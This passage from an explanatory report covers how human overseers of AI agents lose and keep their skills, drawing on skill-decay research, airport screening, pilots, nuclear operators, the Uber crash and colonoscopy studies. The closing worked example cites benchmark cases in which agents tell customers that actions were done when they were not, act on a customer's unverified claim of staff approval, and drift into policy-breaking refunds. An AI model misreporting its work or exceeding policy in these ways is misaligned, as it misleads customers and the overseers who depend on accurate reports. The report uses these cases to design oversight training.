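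Interventions after training, such as having trainees set goals, didn't either. But a goal doesn't give trainees anything to practise on, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the prediction that post-training conditions matter most for overseers. A clerk who resolves to catch every forged invoice still has to wait for one to arrive, whereas a seeded failure provides practice.

Motivation and self-efficacy mattered more for open skills, which people can perform in many ways, than for closed skills, which they should perform the same way each time. Oversight includes both. Suspending an agent is mostly a closed skill because the steps are fixed. Deciding whether a payment needs a closer check is an open skill, so a clerk's motivation should affect that decision more than it affects whether they can suspend an agent.

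Blume and his colleagues also warn that the relationships between predictors and transfer looked consistently stronger when the same person reported both on the same occasion. For example, trainees might use one questionnaire to rate how supportive their manager is and how much of the training they use, and cheerful people may give high ratings to both. If a third of the variation in each rating came from this general tendency, the two would correlate at about 0.33 even if support had no effect.

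An employer should therefore be wary of a survey in which overseers who feel supported also report using their training. It would be better to ask overseers about support and count how many seeded failures they catch.

Common measures of transfer are poorly suited to oversight. According to QIC-WD, some rate how often people use a trained skill, on a scale from "never" to "every day". A clerk who caught the only forged invoice of the year would score close to "never", even though the training had worked.

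The hit rate is a fairer measure for a rare skill, though an employer mostly has to estimate it with seeded failures.

QIC-WD also found that fear of a supervisor's disapproval is associated with more transfer, presumably because people who expect their work to be checked make sure to use the skill. This finding could mislead an employer who applies it to overseers. False alarms are more visible than misses, so the same fear could encourage an overseer to approve doubtful payments.

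### How fast unused skills fade

In 1998, Winfred Arthur and colleagues published the best-known meta-analysis of skill decay. Tatel (2023) reports its results in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*. Less than a day after training, people had lost almost nothing (*d* = −0.01). After more than a year without use, they had lost 1.40 standard deviations, which would put a trainee who had been average at about the 8th percentile of people who had just finished the course.

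Those endpoints are less reliable than they look. Each comes from only three results, and a table in Tatel's dissertation gives the later loss as 1.27. In the same table, the losses between the endpoints don't rise steadily with time: 1.01 after one to seven days, 0.65 after one to three months, 1.39 after three to six months, and 1.03 after six months to a year. People surely don't forget more in a week than in two months, so the studies of different gaps must have used different tasks. The figures therefore show that unused skills decline, but not how quickly any particular skill does.

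The 1998 meta-analysis also found greater losses on cognitive tasks (1.15) than on physical ones (0.75), and on measures of accuracy (1.02) than of speed (0.33). Both differences are bad news for overseers, whose work is mostly cognitive and has to be accurate to be useful.

Corey Tatel and Phillip Ackerman's later, much larger review, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), covers 1,344 effects from 457 reports. It treats the length of the gap as a continuous variable instead of sorting it into bands. For each month without regular use, accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations, while speed and measures that combined the two each fell by 0.06. People lost half of their accuracy gains from training after about 6.5 months, compared with 13 months for speed and 11 for the combined measures.

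At 0.08 a month, the loss of accuracy would be 0.24 after 3 months and 0.96 after 12. This simple multiplication probably understates the loss, because the monthly figure is only the slope of a line that doesn't start at zero. In the version of the analysis in Tatel's dissertation, the formula for accuracy is roughly:

loss = 0.25 + (0.08 × months without use)

The extra 0.25 is a drop that appears even after very short gaps, which is why half the gain disappears so soon. Training had improved accuracy by 1.49 standard deviations on average, and at the monthly rate alone, losing half of that would take more than nine months.

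The table compares the two calculations. It also shows the pass rates the full formula would imply after the gap, for a test that 90% of trainees had passed at the end of the course. These pass rates assume that scores follow a normal curve and vary as much after the gap as before it.

| Months without regular use | Loss from monthly rate alone | Loss from full formula | Share of training gain left | Would still pass |
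|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 68% | 79% |
| 6 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 52% | 71% |
| 9 | 0.72 | 0.95 | 36% | 63% |
| 12 | 0.96 | 1.18 | 20% | 54% |

The review covers only skills with a motor component, such as inserting a breathing tube or putting a golf ball. Oversight mostly lacks a motor component (holding a payment, for example, takes only a click), so these figures may not apply to overseers. If they did, a certificate earned a year ago would be weak evidence that its holder could still do the job.

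It is hard to say whether an overseer's judgment would fade faster or more slowly. The 1998 comparison of cognitive and physical tasks suggests it would fade faster, but its cognitive tasks included memorising nonsense syllables, which people forget quickly because they mean nothing. When Tatel applied the 1998 method to motor skills alone, the loss of accuracy within a week was 0.13, not 1.01. The signs of a forged invoice make sense, so they should be easier to remember than nonsense syllables, but nobody has measured how long people remember them.

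The estimates for long gaps are also uncertain. Of the 493 gaps in Tatel's main analysis, 44% were shorter than a week and only 29 were longer than six months. The length of the gap explained about 14% of the variation in accuracy results, so the average is a poor predictor for any one skill. The straight-line decline can't continue indefinitely, since after about 16 months people would perform worse than before they were trained.

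### Do complex skills last longer?

Overseeing an AI agent is more complicated than juggling or putting, and some evidence suggests that people retain complex skills better. Wang and colleagues' 2013 meta-analysis covered only training relevant to organisations. Tatel reports that it found smaller losses than the 1998 meta-analysis, at 0.71 after three to six months, the longest gap in any of its studies. Losses averaged 0.26 on tasks with many separate steps, compared with 0.50 on tasks with few. They averaged 0.20 on tasks with changing conditions, compared with 0.61 on stable ones.

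One kind of complexity showed the opposite pattern. People lost more skill on tasks that required them to order and time their actions closely (0.45) than on tasks that didn't (0.29). The findings are encouraging for much of an overseer's work, which involves many steps and changing conditions. But stopping an agent before it sends a series of payments may also depend on acting quickly and in the right order, so that skill may fade faster.

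In Tatel's own analysis, complex skills also mostly faded more slowly, although several of the differences were not statistically significant. Accuracy lasted longer on real-world tasks than on artificial laboratory ones. Real-world tasks tend to be more complex, so he could not tell whether complexity or realism made the difference. Perhaps people remember complex skills better because they had to work harder to learn them.

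Another explanation is that a test of a complex task usually takes longer, so people can relearn the skill during the test. Arthur, Naber and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparison of Individual and Team Skill Acquisition, Retention (Decay), and Reacquisition*, point out that this can make complex skills appear more durable than they are. Someone who does badly in the first two minutes of a ten-minute exercise can still get a decent score.

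Relearning may have hidden some of the loss in the larger review too. In more than a quarter of the effects Tatel collected, people did better after the gap than before it. Many of those gaps were very short, but 122 were longer than a week. Tatel tried to use only the first attempt after each gap, but many studies reported just an average over several attempts.

This matters for oversight because a clerk who approves a forged invoice doesn't get that payment back by catching the next one. An employer that tests overseers after a gap in practice should therefore record their results on the first faulty case separately, before the test itself has reminded them what to look for. These first-case results would be useful only when pooled across a team.

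### Ten weeks away from a disaster simulation

Arthur and Naber ran an experiment, not a meta-analysis, and found that trainees quickly lost their skill at a complex task but also quickly relearned it. They taught 81 students, in 27 teams of three, to respond to a simulated explosion on an oil rig. In each ten-minute mission, students could earn up to 600 points by shutting off oil valves and rescuing survivors. In team missions, one student controlled the rig workers, another the helicopters and another the boats. In solo missions, each student controlled all three.

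The students trained for five hours over two days, then returned after a gap that averaged 73 days. Their average solo score had fallen from 141 to 86, and their average team score from 279 to 211. By their third mission of each kind that day, the averages had risen to 162 and 299, higher than at the end of training. The students regained the lost skill within a two-hour session, but an overseer would need it at the start.

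How much the teams' scores fell depended on which mission they did first when they returned. Seventeen teams began with a solo mission, and their team score fell by 35 points from the end of training, compared with 93 points for the ten teams that began with a team mission. Solo scores fell by about 54 points in either order, so doing the team mission first did not refresh individual skills.

Arthur and colleagues think solo practice helped because it made each student run through the whole task, including their teammates' parts. In a team mission, the student flying the helicopters practised only that. Warming up alone can't explain the result either, because a team mission was also a warm-up and didn't improve the solo scores.

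For the invoice agent, a comparable team might be the clerk who puts a payment on hold, the colleague who reviews flagged sessions, and an engineer who can suspend the agent. Before a joint drill, each could work through an incident alone, from the suspicious payment to the agent's suspension. The clerk would then know what to tell the engineer, who would know what the clerk can see.

The evidence for this is promising but limited. The researchers hadn't set out to test solo practice as a refresher, and only ten teams started with a team mission. The difference between the groups was large, at 1.07 standard deviations, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.29 to 1.84. The solo practice also came immediately before the team mission. An emergency seldom leaves time for ten minutes of practice first, and the experiment can't show whether the benefit would last until the next month.

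### Extra practice, spacing and refreshers

Employers can try to slow decay by having trainees keep practising after they reach the required standard, which psychologists call overlearning. Tatel cites a 1992 meta-analysis by Driskell and colleagues in which overlearning moderately improved retention (*d* = 0.63). The 1998 meta-analysis of skill decay found little sign of a benefit, but 87% of its studies didn't report enough to tell how much extra practice people had done.

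Tatel suspects that overlearning matters mainly for relatively simple tasks. Its benefit may come from practising until a skill is nearly automatic, and few people get that far with a complicated skill during a course. He gives soldiers who repeatedly assemble and disassemble a weapon as one exception.

A few parts of an overseer's job are worth overlearning, such as how to suspend the agent and whom to call. These steps are short and fixed, and people may need them under pressure. Extra practice at judging payments is riskier if it reuses the same cases, because trainees may memorise which ones are forged. They would need new cases each time, which take more work to write.

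Spreading practice out should help too. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Distribution of Practice Effect* (Donovan and Radosevich, 1999) pooled 63 studies and found that people who spaced their practice performed 0.46 standard deviations better than those who did it all at once. The benefit seemed to vary by task. An employer with two hours a year for refresher training would probably do better to hold a half-hour session every three months than a single two-hour session. Even if spacing had no direct benefit, this would shorten the longest gap between sessions from twelve months to three.

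Refreshers can be much shorter than the original course because relearning is faster than learning. In one of the earliest studies, published in 1906, a researcher named Swift practised typewriting for 50 days, stopped for more than two years, and then retrained over 11 days. He needed less practice than he had the first time. Swift tested only himself, but similar studies of the period reached the same conclusion, and the students in the oil rig experiment also recovered their skills quickly.

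There is much less research on what a refresher should contain. Arthur and Naber's team describes the work on slowing decay as limited and focused on individuals. Some of it comes from Annette Kluge and Barbara Frank, who have compared kinds of refresher for people running a simulated industrial process. That is closer to an overseer's job than typing or golf is, but refreshers for overseers of AI agents would still need their own trials.

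### What depends on using the skill

For overseers, the opportunity to perform is closer to a precondition for transfer than one factor among several. If a clerk sees no forged invoices for a year, managers' support does little for the clerk's skill at spotting them unless managers provide time and cases for practice.

The stable effects on behaviour in Arthur and Bennett's meta-analysis probably also depend on regular use, so they don't apply to the rarest parts of an overseer's job. The findings on ability and motivation apply in part. Able and motivated trainees should learn more about forged invoices to begin with, so they can forget more before they fall below the required standard. The studies don't show that these trainees also forget an unused skill more slowly.

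The general pattern of decay almost certainly carries over to overseeing AI systems, since it appears in skills as different as typing and disaster response, but the rate of decay does not. An employer could reasonably use Tatel and Ackerman's figures to choose a first interval for refreshers, such as three months, and then change it after testing its own overseers at different gaps.

The most useful result for overseers comes from Tatel's analysis, where infrequent chances to perform during the gap slowed the loss of accuracy by 0.06 standard deviations a month, most of the average loss of 0.08. Those chances included earlier tests, access to simulators and clinical placements, so they didn't have to be real emergencies. A session of seeded failures would be a similar chance for overseers.

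Only a tenth of the accuracy effects behind this result came from studies with such opportunities, and Tatel compared different studies, not people randomly assigned to more or less practice. He found no clear benefit for speed. Still, the accuracy result fits the theory of transfer, and an employer would lose little by acting on it.

The result also means that testing people's skills affects how well they retain them. If an employer tests the same overseers after three, six and twelve months, the earlier tests serve as practice, so the scores at twelve months will be higher than those of people left alone for the whole year. The employer would have to test a different group each time to measure decay without use, although testing everyone repeatedly would help keep their skills up.

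Real work also gives overseers some practice, but much more in some skills than in others. In the earlier worked example, daily false alarms keep the clerk in practice at opening a supplier's record and checking a request, but a forged invoice turns up only about once a year. The clerk may therefore stay quick and confident at investigating payments while forgetting what a forgery looks like.

A refresher that samples failures in proportion to how often they occur would repeat the practice overseers already get on the job. An employer could instead record when each overseer last saw each kind of failure, real or seeded, and choose the next practice cases from the kinds that person has gone longest without seeing.

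## Records from jobs where people rarely have to step in

Airports, airlines and nuclear plants have spent decades preparing people for events that most of them will rarely or never face. Their records are harder to interpret than experiments, because no country randomly assigns some of its pilots to go without emergency training. But the records cover experienced people doing real jobs, while many of the experiments tested students for a few hours.

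### Baggage screeners and planted threats

Airport screeners look at X-ray images of bags all day, but hardly any of the bags contain a weapon, so screeners get little practice at spotting one. Threat image projection software gives them some of that practice by occasionally inserting a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real bag. A screener who flags the bag learns straight away that the threat was fictional, and one who clears it learns that they missed something. A miss puts nobody at risk because the weapon isn't really in the bag.

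An employer could plant bad payments among the invoice clerk's real ones in much the same way. At one in every 100, the clerk would see two a day, or about 500 in a working year, compared with roughly ten real serious errors. With 500 test cases, the 95% confidence interval around a hit rate of 80% would extend only about 3.5 percentage points either way, so the employer could tell a mediocre clerk from an excellent one. The tests would also be unannounced, which is necessary for measuring typical performance. All this assumes that planted bad payments are as hard to spot as real bad ones. If the planted ones share some quirk, clerks may learn to look for that instead.

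Planting one threat per 100 cases still leaves threats rare, and people are worse at finding rare things, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage task in which people missed four times as many targets when 1% of bags contained one as when 50% did. Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues found the same effect in trained airport screeners, and radiologists show it too.

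According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of the targets when at most a tenth of cases contain one. The paper also cites miss rates of up to 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. The screeners' figure comes from undercover tests, where the testers presumably try to hide things well, so rarity probably explains only part of that rate.

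Older experiments on attention mostly used brief signals that people could miss by looking away. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that an X-ray image stays on the screen until the person moves on. The same is true of the clerk's payments, so having to decide every case does not stop people from missing the rare bad one.

Part of the effect comes from a stricter threshold. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, people have fewer hits and fewer false alarms, and decide more quickly that nothing is there. The earlier calculations showed that a strict threshold can be sensible when errors are rare. But people also look at fewer objects in each image, so they collect less evidence. In an overseer's logs, this might appear as a gradual fall in the number of records opened per payment.

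Habit may contribute too. People who press "clear" hundreds of times in a row can start pressing it before they have finished looking. If the clerk does this, a short delay before each approval takes effect might help by giving them time to take it back, and it would be easy to add.

Wolfe's group tried seven ways of reducing the prevalence effect. Having two people search together, making people slow down, and adding a common kind of target alongside the rare one all failed to improve detection of rare targets. The last result counts against the argument that correcting wrong cost codes every day keeps a clerk ready to spot forged invoices.

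The only method that worked was to interrupt the ordinary work with short bursts in which targets were common and people got feedback. People then found more of the rare targets in the ordinary work, even though they got no feedback there. They also raised more false alarms, the same trade-off as in the earlier worked example. An employer would have to decide whether catching more errors was worth the extra false alarms.

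Planted cases may not be the best use of money where errors are extremely serious. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting extra cases with a target did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. But double screening doubles the hours of checking, while planting one case per 100 adds about 1%.

Screeners trained only on known weapons may also miss new ones. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with ‘targetless’ search training* describes teaching novices to recognise 14 categories of safe item so that anything else would stand out. Across four experiments with a simulated baggage task, people trained this way could search effectively. This training could suit overseers of AI agents well. A clerk who knows well what a normal change of bank details looks like has some chance of noticing a kind of fraud that no course covered.

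### Airline pilots and the skills they keep

Airline pilots typically return to a simulator every six or twelve months to practise emergencies, such as an engine failure, and to take tests. They need this partly because some flying skills fade faster than others. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1971 study of pilots who stopped flying for four months. The pilots kept most of their skill at scanning instruments and handling the controls, but their cognitive skills, such as recalling procedures and picturing where the aircraft was, deteriorated significantly.

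Airline pilots fly often, but automation does much of the work. Casner and colleagues studied how this affects the skills pilots need when automation is unavailable. They put 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator and turned off different parts of the automation.

The pilots could still fly by hand with few serious errors, although only two of them ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display showing which control movements to make) switched off. They did much worse at navigating without the flight computer. None of them practised this, and only one completed the exercise without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the landing.

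The researchers then secretly disabled the system that warns pilots about faulty instruments and introduced three faults.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Cross-checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow altimeter | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed from their assigned altitude |
| Wrong heading | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their assigned heading |
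| Wrong airspeed on every display | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 came close enough to a stall to trigger the warning |

Nearly all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, and the main problem was how they responded. The five pilots who did not check another altimeter all strayed from their altitude. When the stall warning first went off, 14 pilots lowered the nose but only five added thrust. A course for overseers should therefore continue each exercise until the trainee has done something about the failure.

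Seven of the pilots said that their airline's recurrent training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings. They did no better on any of the three faults than the other nine. With groups this small, chance could create a difference or hide a real benefit, so this doesn't show that the training was useless. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines have pilots practise a few familiar failures and that this doesn't prepare them for others. If they are right, practising on new examples of the same few failures would not be enough for overseers either.

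Attention also seems to matter. With the flight computer on, the pilots' thoughts were unrelated to the flight about 20% of the time, compared with 5% without it. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and triggered more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues think that pilots who follow what the automation is doing retain their cognitive skills better. The study had 16 pilots and no random assignment, so it can't confirm this. It also has no record of how well these pilots navigated earlier in their careers, so it can't prove that their skills declined.

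NASA training slides list faded cognitive skills and loss of awareness as reasons abnormal events still lead to accidents. The slides cite Casner's study, though, so they add little independent support.

Casner's results suggest choosing carefully which part of the work overseers practise without AI. Handling the controls was the skill that had survived best. The clerk's equivalent is typing in a payment by hand, which would be a waste of time to practise. The clerk needs practice at working out what should happen next and why two records disagree.

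### Requalification at nuclear plants

Nuclear reactor operators in the United States must regularly show that they can still do the job. Under the federal rule reproduced on FindLaw, each licensed operator must complete a requalification programme that lasts no more than 24 months and is approved by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Operators must also pass a comprehensive written examination and an annual operating test. They have to practise a list of events, from reactor startup to loss of coolant, some every year and the rest every two years.

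According to the NRC, plants typically divide the 24 months into training cycles and repeat each cycle in successive weeks for different crews. Later crews could therefore hear what is in the test before they take it, and staff in an accounts department could hear about seeded failures in the same way. The NRC inspects the programme every two years and can examine the test records.

US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, make renewal of an operator's licence depend on requalification, test results and past performance. The AI Act attaches no such conditions to an overseer's "necessary competence".

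A 1987 amendment added simulator training and simulator tests to the requirements (Federal Register, 1994). It also referred to a "systems approach to training", which starts by analyzing the job, derives learning objectives from that analysis, and ends by revising the course based on how trained people perform at work. This approach covers most of what Salas and Cannon-Bowers asked for, although it barely addresses trainees' motivation.

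The evidence that requalification works is indirect. Every licensed operator has to do it, so there is no comparison group, and serious accidents are too rare to show which plants have better programmes. The annual tests measure maximum performance, meaning whether operators can handle a simulated emergency when they know an examiner is watching. They can't show how closely operators watch the panels on an ordinary night.

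Requalification is still a reasonable precaution, because research on other skills suggests that operators would get worse without it. But an employer who copied the nuclear industry's training would be adopting a plausible design without knowing how much of the industry's safety record comes from training rather than engineering, procedures or inspection.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was developing the driving system, and an Uber operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the operator had been operating the car for about 19 minutes.

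An Uber automated test vehicle hit and killed a pedestrian at 39 miles an hour. According to the European Transport Safety Council's summary, *“Inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal Uber automated test vehicle crash*, the system had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, enough time for a car at that speed to travel about 320 feet. The operator did not see the pedestrian in time because, according to the National Transportation Safety Board, the operator had been distracted by her personal phone throughout the trip.

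More driving training would hardly have helped the operator, since any competent driver knows to brake for a pedestrian. She failed to watch the road, which is a failure of typical performance. Uber had rules against using a phone at the wheel, so she presumably knew not to do that too.

The NTSB put much of the blame on Uber, citing its poor assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of the operators, and lack of adequate ways to deal with automation complacency. It also faulted the state's oversight and noted that the pedestrian was impaired by drugs and had crossed outside a crosswalk.

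Uber made the supervision problem worse by cutting the number of operators in each car from two to one some months before the crash. It could check afterwards what its operators had been doing, but rarely did. So an operator could look at a phone on trip after trip without a colleague or manager finding out.

Nobody can tell whether a second operator would have prevented this death. Wolfe's pairs of searchers did no better than people working alone, so adding a person doesn't automatically improve detection. But a passenger can notice a colleague looking at a phone far more easily than a searcher can spot a rare target, and most people would put the phone away with someone else there.

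The Uber crash suggests that employers who already train their overseers could also check the overseers' logs and whether managers read them. If the clerk's logs contain an approval every two seconds and no manager has looked at them for six months, the employer has the same problem as Uber, and another training course would not fix it.

### Endoscopists with and without AI

Some doctors now do work that resembles overseeing AI. During a colonoscopy, software can mark anything that looks like a polyp, and the endoscopist (the doctor doing the examination) has to decide whether each mark is right and find any polyps the software misses. The main targets are adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

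Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months afterwards, when the centres used the software on some days but not others. The share of these colonoscopies that found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

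Lack of practice is an unlikely cause of this, although people often describe it as a loss of skill. The endoscopists did 648 unaided examinations in the later period, compared with 795 before. They had an average of nearly 28 years' experience and were still looking for adenomas every week, so they would not normally forget how to recognise one.

If AI did cause the drop, it more likely changed how the endoscopists searched than their ability to recognise adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that relying on AI made the endoscopists less motivated, focused and responsible when they worked without it. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopies when AI was marking polyps. In that case, a refresher course on recognising adenomas would do little to help, because the endoscopists would still have the skill but not be using it fully.

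Something else that changed at the same time may have caused the result instead. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Their total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that the heavier workload might explain the result.

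The patients were also younger (median age 59 instead of 62), and a larger share were men. Adjusting for age and sex hardly changed the result, but the researchers had no data on how long the endoscopists spent inspecting each colon, which a rushed doctor might cut short. The two centres with the highest detection rates before AI also had the largest drops. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency for unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

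Another of their figures makes it more plausible that the patients or workload changed. Endoscopists using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from the 28.4% the same group had found without AI a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues interpret this as a sign that earlier trials exaggerated AI's benefits, because doctors in the comparison groups had become worse at working without it. But the rate would also fall, with or without AI, if doctors were busier or patients had fewer adenomas. The difference between 28.4% and 25.3% is small enough to be due to chance.

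The harm to patients is also uncertain. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per colonoscopy was almost the same before and after (0.062 and 0.063).

Several doctors responded in letters to the journal. In one, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that some change in skills is normal when a tool takes over part of a job, because people direct their attention elsewhere. They wrote that this change becomes dangerous if hospitals don't preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommended regular practice with the AI off and separate audits of how well people perform with and without it. Budzyń and his co-authors replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that the field needed rigorous trials.

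Later evidence is more reassuring. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. Among the six experienced endoscopists, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after its removal. Among the seven less experienced ones, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3%. After adjustment, neither group's final rate differed significantly from its initial rate.

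Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so the disagreement is not between rival research groups. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the drop in Poland could be temporary, because the endoscopists there were still using AI on other days, while those in Norway had stopped. They also used a different measure, which ignores the smallest polyps.

That explanation does not fit the results of *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), a three-year study of one centre with AI in half of its examination rooms. The endoscopists worked both with and without AI throughout, as in Poland, but their unaided detection did not decline. However, three years of ordinary experience may have improved their skills enough to hide a loss. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura's group agreed that studies of deskilling differ too much to support firm conclusions.

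A press article, *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), reported that deskilling is starting to happen in medicine, computer science and other fields, and cited a survey in which 77% of US physicians worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. The evidence for colonoscopy is too mixed to support such a definite claim. A hospital or an accounts department would do better to measure how its own staff perform with and without AI than to assume either a large loss of skill or none.

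### How these jobs compare with overseeing AI

The table compares the five jobs with overseeing an AI agent on four conditions that affect how well training can work.

| Job | How stable the failures are | Realistic simulator | Feedback on misses | Who pays for practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baggage screener | Fairly stable; hiding places vary | Yes, the normal screen | Immediate for planted threats, unlikely for real ones | The security service, in small amounts of working time |
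| Airline pilot | Stable for each type of aircraft | Yes, but expensive | From instructors, or from the aircraft itself | The airline, because the law requires it |
| Nuclear operator | Stable for each plant | Yes | From instructors and test results | The plant's owner, because the law requires it |
| Automated-vehicle test driver | Change with the software | Partly | From near misses, crashes, or video if someone reviews it | The developer |
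| Endoscopist | Adenomas are stable; the AI's mistakes may change | Partly | Little, unless a later examination or a cancer reveals the miss | The hospital, and patients if working without AI misses more |
| Overseer of an AI agent | Can change with every release | Easy to copy the screens, hard to create new kinds of failure | Often late or absent | The employer, usually with no duty to provide it |

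The biggest difficulty for overseers is that the ways AI systems fail can change. A nuclear plant can plan two years of practice because the reactor will change little in that time, but an AI agent may go through several versions. The newer US rules for nuclear plants, also in the eCFR, require training that maintains skills "specific to the facility design". For an AI agent, the equivalent would be training specific to the current version. Practicing at a fixed interval, such as every three months, would still help slow skill decay, but it can't ensure that the practice cases are up to date.

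A simulator should be easier to build for the clerk than for a pilot. Airlines need elaborate machines because a cockpit moves and has hundreds of controls. The clerk works at a screen, so a copy of the approval page filled with recorded sessions would look almost exactly like the job. The employer would still lack a good supply of failures to put in it. Engineers understand how an altimeter can go wrong well enough to imitate it, but nobody can list in advance how the next version of an agent will fail.

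Airlines also benefit because many of them fly the same aircraft and investigators publish accident reports, so a failure at one airline can become a training exercise at all the others. Many companies likewise use the same AI agents, so a provider could collect failures from its customers and turn them into practice cases, though confidentiality could be an obstacle.

Overseers get the worst feedback on the real errors they miss. Even threat image projection doesn't solve this, because a screener who lets a real weapon through may never hear about it. An employer can get slightly better feedback on payments by rechecking a random sample a few weeks later, when suppliers have had time to complain. But at the error rate in the worked example, only about one in ten samples of 500 payments would contain a serious error.

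The cost of practice explains much of the difference between these jobs. If a nuclear plant has six crews and one is always in training, training takes up about 17% of its operators' paid time. The half-hour refresher every three months suggested earlier would take about 0.1% of the clerk's year. Even that may be hard to get approved, because the company bought the agent to save the clerk's time. The law requires all airlines to pay for simulator sessions, so they can't undercut each other by skipping them. A company that trains its overseers well has no such protection, and a competitor that doesn't could undercut it.

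### What an employer could borrow

Planted cases with immediate feedback carry over best to overseeing AI. They suit a job made up of many short decisions on a screen and take little working time. But an employer needs to make sure approving a planted payment doesn't send any money. This is easy with single payments and harder with an agent that works through many steps, because an error planted at the third step would change everything after it. With such an agent, inserting a complete recorded session would be safer than tampering with a live one.

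Short bursts of practice with many errors to catch also look promising, especially before a shift. The evidence comes from visual search in a laboratory, so an employer should count false alarms as well as hits before making this practice routine. There is less evidence for teaching overseers what correct work looks like, but it may stay useful when the failures change, since genuine invoices will probably look much the same next year.

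The supervision that Uber neglected would also work for AI oversight with few changes. Managers can review a sample of overseers' logs and ask about what they find, without knowing what the next failure will look like. This could easily feel like surveillance, so managers should tell overseers in advance what they will check and why.

Requalification partly applies to AI oversight. An employer can make a certificate expire, test people every year and keep a list of events that everyone must practise, but it can't copy a stable syllabus or rely on a regulator to approve the programme. An old list might even do harm if people who had practised the events on it believed they were ready for a new version of the agent.

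Practicing without AI depends on a person still being able to do the whole job. An endoscopist can examine a colon unaided, and the clerk can match a few invoices by hand each week. Someone who supervises an agent writing thousands of lines of code a day can't reproduce that work, but could still write or check a small piece of it. Hospitals also have to consider whether patients get worse care when the AI is off, while a clerk who matches an invoice by hand mostly just takes longer.

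Overseers of some AI agents have an advantage over pilots because they can pause the work without taking it over. A pilot who switches off the autopilot still has to fly and land the aircraft. The invoice clerk can usually put a payment on hold, leave everything else as it is and ask for help, so an employer can spend most of the clerk's practice time on recognising failures and much less on taking over the work. It may not be safe to pause an agent that manages a power grid or a hospital's medicine supply, and its overseers would need training much more like a pilot's.

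## A worked training programme and how to test it

The example in this section is an online retailer whose AI agents issue refunds and change customer records. The retailer and all its figures are invented. Twelve overseers each review about 150 of the agents' proposed actions a day, with just under three minutes for each. About one action in 3,000 contains a serious error, so each overseer encounters one roughly every 20 working days.

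### Deciding what to teach

The retailer pools serious errors from all twelve overseers' logs, including errors that came to light only when a customer complained. The team meets about three a week, so six months of logs contain plenty to study. An analyst then gives everyone the same 20 faulty cases and uses cognitive task analysis to find out how some people caught errors that others missed. This produces five training objectives, most of which match failures that researchers have described in similar agents:

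1. Notice when the agent is dealing with the wrong order or customer. In a live customer-service case from *CARE* (2026), the customer named one merchant, but the agent looked up an order from another. The customer then confirmed the wrong order, and the agent passed the conversation to a person without ever checking the right one.
2. Check what the agent did as well as what it told the customer. In a test conversation from *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), a customer confirmed a change of address, but the agent kept asking for confirmation and never updated the database. One task in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) asks for a goodwill credit that none of the agent's tools can issue, so any message confirming the credit is false.
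3. Trace a claimed approval to its source. Another task in that benchmark includes a comment in which the customer claims that a member of staff has already agreed to a full refund.
4. Spot a habit that breaks policy across many cases. *MemEvoBench* (2026) describes the risk that an agent remembers giving full refunds for lost parcels and starts giving them for parcels that customers signed for. Each refund might look reasonable by itself.
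5. Hold an action or pause an agent quickly, and tell an engineer which customers it may have affected.

The retailer wants the team to catch at least 80% of seeded failures while wrongly holding no more than 2% of correct actions, though both targets are guesses.

The analysis also reveals a problem that training can't fix. In a test case from *LedgerAgent* (2026), an agent offers to refund $989.70 to a customer's Mastercard, although the customer paid with a gift card and the shop's policy doesn't allow the switch. The retailer's agents make the same mistake, and its approval screen doesn't show how the customer paid, so even the best overseer with unlimited time can't catch the error from that screen.

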